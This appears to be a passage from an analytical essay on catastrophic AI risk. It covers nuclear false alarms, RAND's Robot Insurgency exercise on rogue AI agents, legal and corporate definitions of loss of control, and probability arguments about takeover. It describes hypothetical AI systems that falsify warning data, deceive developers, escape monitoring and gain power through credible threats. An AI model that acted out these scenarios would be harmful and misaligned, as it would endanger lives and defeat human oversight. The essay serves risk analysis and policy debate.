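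False data has already caused nuclear alarms by accident. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter jets took off, but within minutes officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles had been launched. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no second source that could confirm or disprove the warning in time. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, and the satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

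An AI trying to start a war would have to falsify the independent sources that the officers in Colorado checked, or act when there was no time to check them. An American president might have less than ten minutes to respond to a missile warning, and the Patriot crews in Iraq made fatal mistakes under similar pressure.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement does not address deception, or AI tools that interpret satellite images for the officers who brief a president.

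The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* also covers these surrounding systems. It calls for independent review, records of what the software did, and tests of how people behave when using it. Such tests might have shown how readily a Patriot crew would trust a wrong classification.

In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke doubt that swarms of autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk in the near term, because armies could not afford to produce enough of them. They are more worried about nuclear weapons, which already exist and could be launched over a single false belief. They describe six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces and their command systems could make escalation more likely.

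### Fifty people face a robot insurgency

In spring 2025 RAND began running Robot Insurgency, an exercise about rogue AI agents. Over two months, 50 people in four groups played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which advises the American president in a crisis. Seven were current or former senior officials, and ten had worked in government at other levels. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

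Each two-hour session had two turns. The scenario begins after a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have occurred around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor asked the group what the president should do.

The players' answers depended on whom they suspected.

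| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | What they wanted from China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a wider conflict, for example over Taiwan | Nothing, as China would be the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Membership of the coalition |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Immediate cooperation |

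A government can't mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while working closely with it on network security, so identifying the attacker mattered a great deal. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

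All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. The groups did not know which machines were most at risk, and many of the machines had foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building in physical off switches that hostile software could not override.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have seized factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. All the groups wanted to strike back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer has separately judged extremely unlikely to work. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck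 equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is or whether AI agents could seize factories, because RAND wrote the attack into the script. It also cannot show how well the players' responses would work, since no opponent reacted to them. The script identified the culprit after one week, whereas investigators of the real attacks in Poland still disagreed about who was responsible eight months later.

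A game like this can show what decision-makers would want to know and which of their plans conflict. All four groups struggled with the same question, which is useful evidence, although 50 players, most of them analysts, are a small and unusual sample. RAND modestly presents the method as a way to explore problems whose structure is still unclear. It published the results in October 2025, and its main recommendations concerned preparation: faster analysis of attacks, tougher infrastructure and a response plan written in advance.

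### Physical means and physical consequences

Even a nuclear war that killed five billion people would not count as extinction under RAND's definition. Other definitions have much lower thresholds, and they differ on whether an AI must use physical means, such as seizing a machine, or only has to cause physical consequences, such as deaths.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats loss of control as a matter of who can direct the AI. Companies tend to define severe harm by its size. OpenAI does this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic did it in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, combines the amount of harm with a list of causes.

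| Document | What counts | Must the AI use physical means? | Must there be physical consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's extinction study | The death of every human | Yes | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, on loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | No | No |
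| Anthropic, 2023 | Large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No | Probably not |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident | No | No |

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the model contributes to the harm in one of these ways: it gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it escapes the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. An AI that held a power grid hostage and collected a $2 billion ransom would qualify even if it never opened a circuit breaker. The 26 deaths in RAND's exercise would not qualify by themselves, though the injuries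 and damage in such an attack might.

Another part of the law requires developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would not qualify under that clause, although it might fall under another one about models that deceive their developers.

European regulators take a view closer to that of the International AI Safety Report. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the four systemic risks in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: attacks on computers; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This can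 happen inside a data centre, without the model controlling any physical machinery.

Most of these definitions conflict with a narrow version of the sceptics' first premise, that a catastrophe requires large physical effects. That does not refute the sceptics, because the definitions serve different purposes. A law has to specify when a company must act, and waiting for thousands of deaths would defeat its purpose. A definition based on loss of control can cover the period before any harm occurs, when people may still be able to disconnect the system.

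How close current systems are to these thresholds also matters. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems are not capable of causing loss of control. That report came out in February, before the summer's break-ins. The finding may well still hold, because the companies could still shut their agents down in those incidents, but models have become more capable since.

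### Five obstacles or ten routes

Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Axios lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. These figures may not be comparable, because some people count only extinction as doom and others include loss of control. Hinton said that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

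One source of disagreement is how people combine probabilities. Steckler relies on what he calls "compounding unlikelihood", and some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. If a takeover requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, the probability that all five happen is:

0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or 0.24%

People who are more worried point out that an AI could try many routes and needs only one to work. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

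1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

The second answer is about 75 times as high as the first, although both sets of assumptions sound cautious. Both calculations treat the events as independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't change the probability of the others. Independence is unlikely when the same AI attempts all of them.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the AI is extremely capable. If it is, each of the five steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The average chance of each step is still 30% (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1). But the chance of all five happening rises to about 15%, roughly 60 times the original answer, because an AI that can take one step can probably take the rest.

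Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, ran into this problem in August 2015. He described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and suggested a 50% chance for each, which gives about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Surviving the early stages was a good sign that he could survive the later ones, although one result cannot prove a forecast wrong.

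Dependence between steps can also make the later ones harder. Steckler expects people to become more alert to AI risks over the time a takeover would need. If an AI hijacked some cars without achieving anything lasting, armies would probably check their own software, which would make the next step less likely.

The ten routes are not independent either. Suppose all ten require the AI to escape its developer's monitoring, which has a 5% chance, and each then works 40% of the time. Each route still has a 2% chance overall (0.05 × 0.4). But if the escape fails, all ten fail, so the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 5%.

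The probabilities of the individual steps or routes leave a wide range of possible answers.

| Calculation | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, all necessary, 30% each | 0.24% | 0% | 30% |
| Ten routes, one sufficient, 2% each | 18% | 2% | 20% |

The highest figure for the steps applies if they all succeed or fail together. That is also when the lowest figure for the routes applies, because ten routes that succeed or fail together are no better than one. The two ranges overlap, so someone could accept both sets of numbers without contradiction.

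The two sides also tend to disagree about how hard a single route is. If each of the ten routes needed its own five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one route succeeded would be 2.4%. The combined chance is high only if each route is reasonably easy or there are a great many routes.

Joseph Carlsmith, an American philosopher, dealt with part of the problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He also multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, but estimated each one on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened. His six steps run from the development of advanced AI systems to an existential catastrophe, and he put the probability of that catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

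Most of the dispute about physical control bears on Carlsmith's fifth step, in which AI systems that are already seeking power in harmful ways go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He gave this step a 40% chance. Someone convinced by Steckler's account of guarded, offline weapons might give it 4%, which would reduce Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5% to about 0.5%. A reader who thinks AI could rule through people, without seizing the weapons, would have much less reason to lower the 40%.

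### Methods nobody listed

In the extinction study, Vermeer's team gives no reason why a future AI would keep to three methods that humans have already thought of. The team was trying to predict the plans of something that might be far more intelligent than its members. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on threats to humanity, points out this obvious weakness in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*.

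The hypothesis that nobody can describe an AI extinction threat makes this problem worse, because one convincing scenario would disprove it but three unconvincing ones cannot establish it. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to develop crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. He valued games partly because a human opponent might do something a player had not thought of. The Robot Insurgency exercise lacked this advantage because nobody played the AI.

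On the other hand, no evidence could answer the objection that "it will think of something". A reader of the Observatory's post complained that it should have included a concrete example of a method that RAND had missed. New methods would also have to obey physical limits. Neither the sulphur hexafluoride calculation nor the time it takes to build a robot factory depends on who is planning the attack.

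*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) tries an approach that may depend less on imagining attacks. Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, also worked on this paper. It derives three indicators of risk from the mathematical models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems. Such indicators could in principle show that AI systems were spreading in a worrying way before anyone knew how they might do harm.

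The Observatory's second, stronger criticism is that an AI that wanted control would need to do much less than RAND's scenarios require, because conquerors rarely kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, then surrendered, so about one death for every 8,000 people was enough. An AI that had gained control could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, if it wanted to.

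The ratio understates what the Germans needed. Their army had already overrun much of the country, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had died in the fighting, and the bombers could have moved on to other cities. The Dutch surrendered because Germany had the aircraft and troops to make its threat credible. An AI would need something comparable, or enough people willing to act for it. The example therefore suggests that a takeover would require fewer deaths, but would still require physical power.

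The opposite complaint is that dramatic scenarios draw attention away from nearer harms. Steckler believes that poorly controlled military AI already poses large threats well short of a takeover. He advises safety campaigners to concentrate on those threats because many of the solutions would also reduce the more extreme risks, and because officials are likely to dismiss stories about a robot uprising. RAND did present an uprising scenario to at least 17 people with government experience, but it had invited many of them because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it.

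Some of Vermeer's colleagues have similar priorities. The Debrief quotes Nidhi Kalra, a senior information scientist at RAND, who calls AI "gas on the fire" and worries more about the dangers it could worsen, such as climate change and nuclear war.

The claim about attention can be tested, at least for the public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Readers can worry about both at once, but parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. The experiments did not measure how these are allocated.

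The case for many precautions depends little on who is right. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever turned hostile.

The choice is harder for measures that require large sacrifices and help mainly in the extreme case, such as pausing AI development. Vermeer opposes a halt because people value AI's benefits highly and the danger is so uncertain. The Observatory considers it irresponsible to wait and see. The extinction study cannot settle this disagreement because it examined whether an AI could kill everyone and did not weigh that danger against the benefits people would give up.
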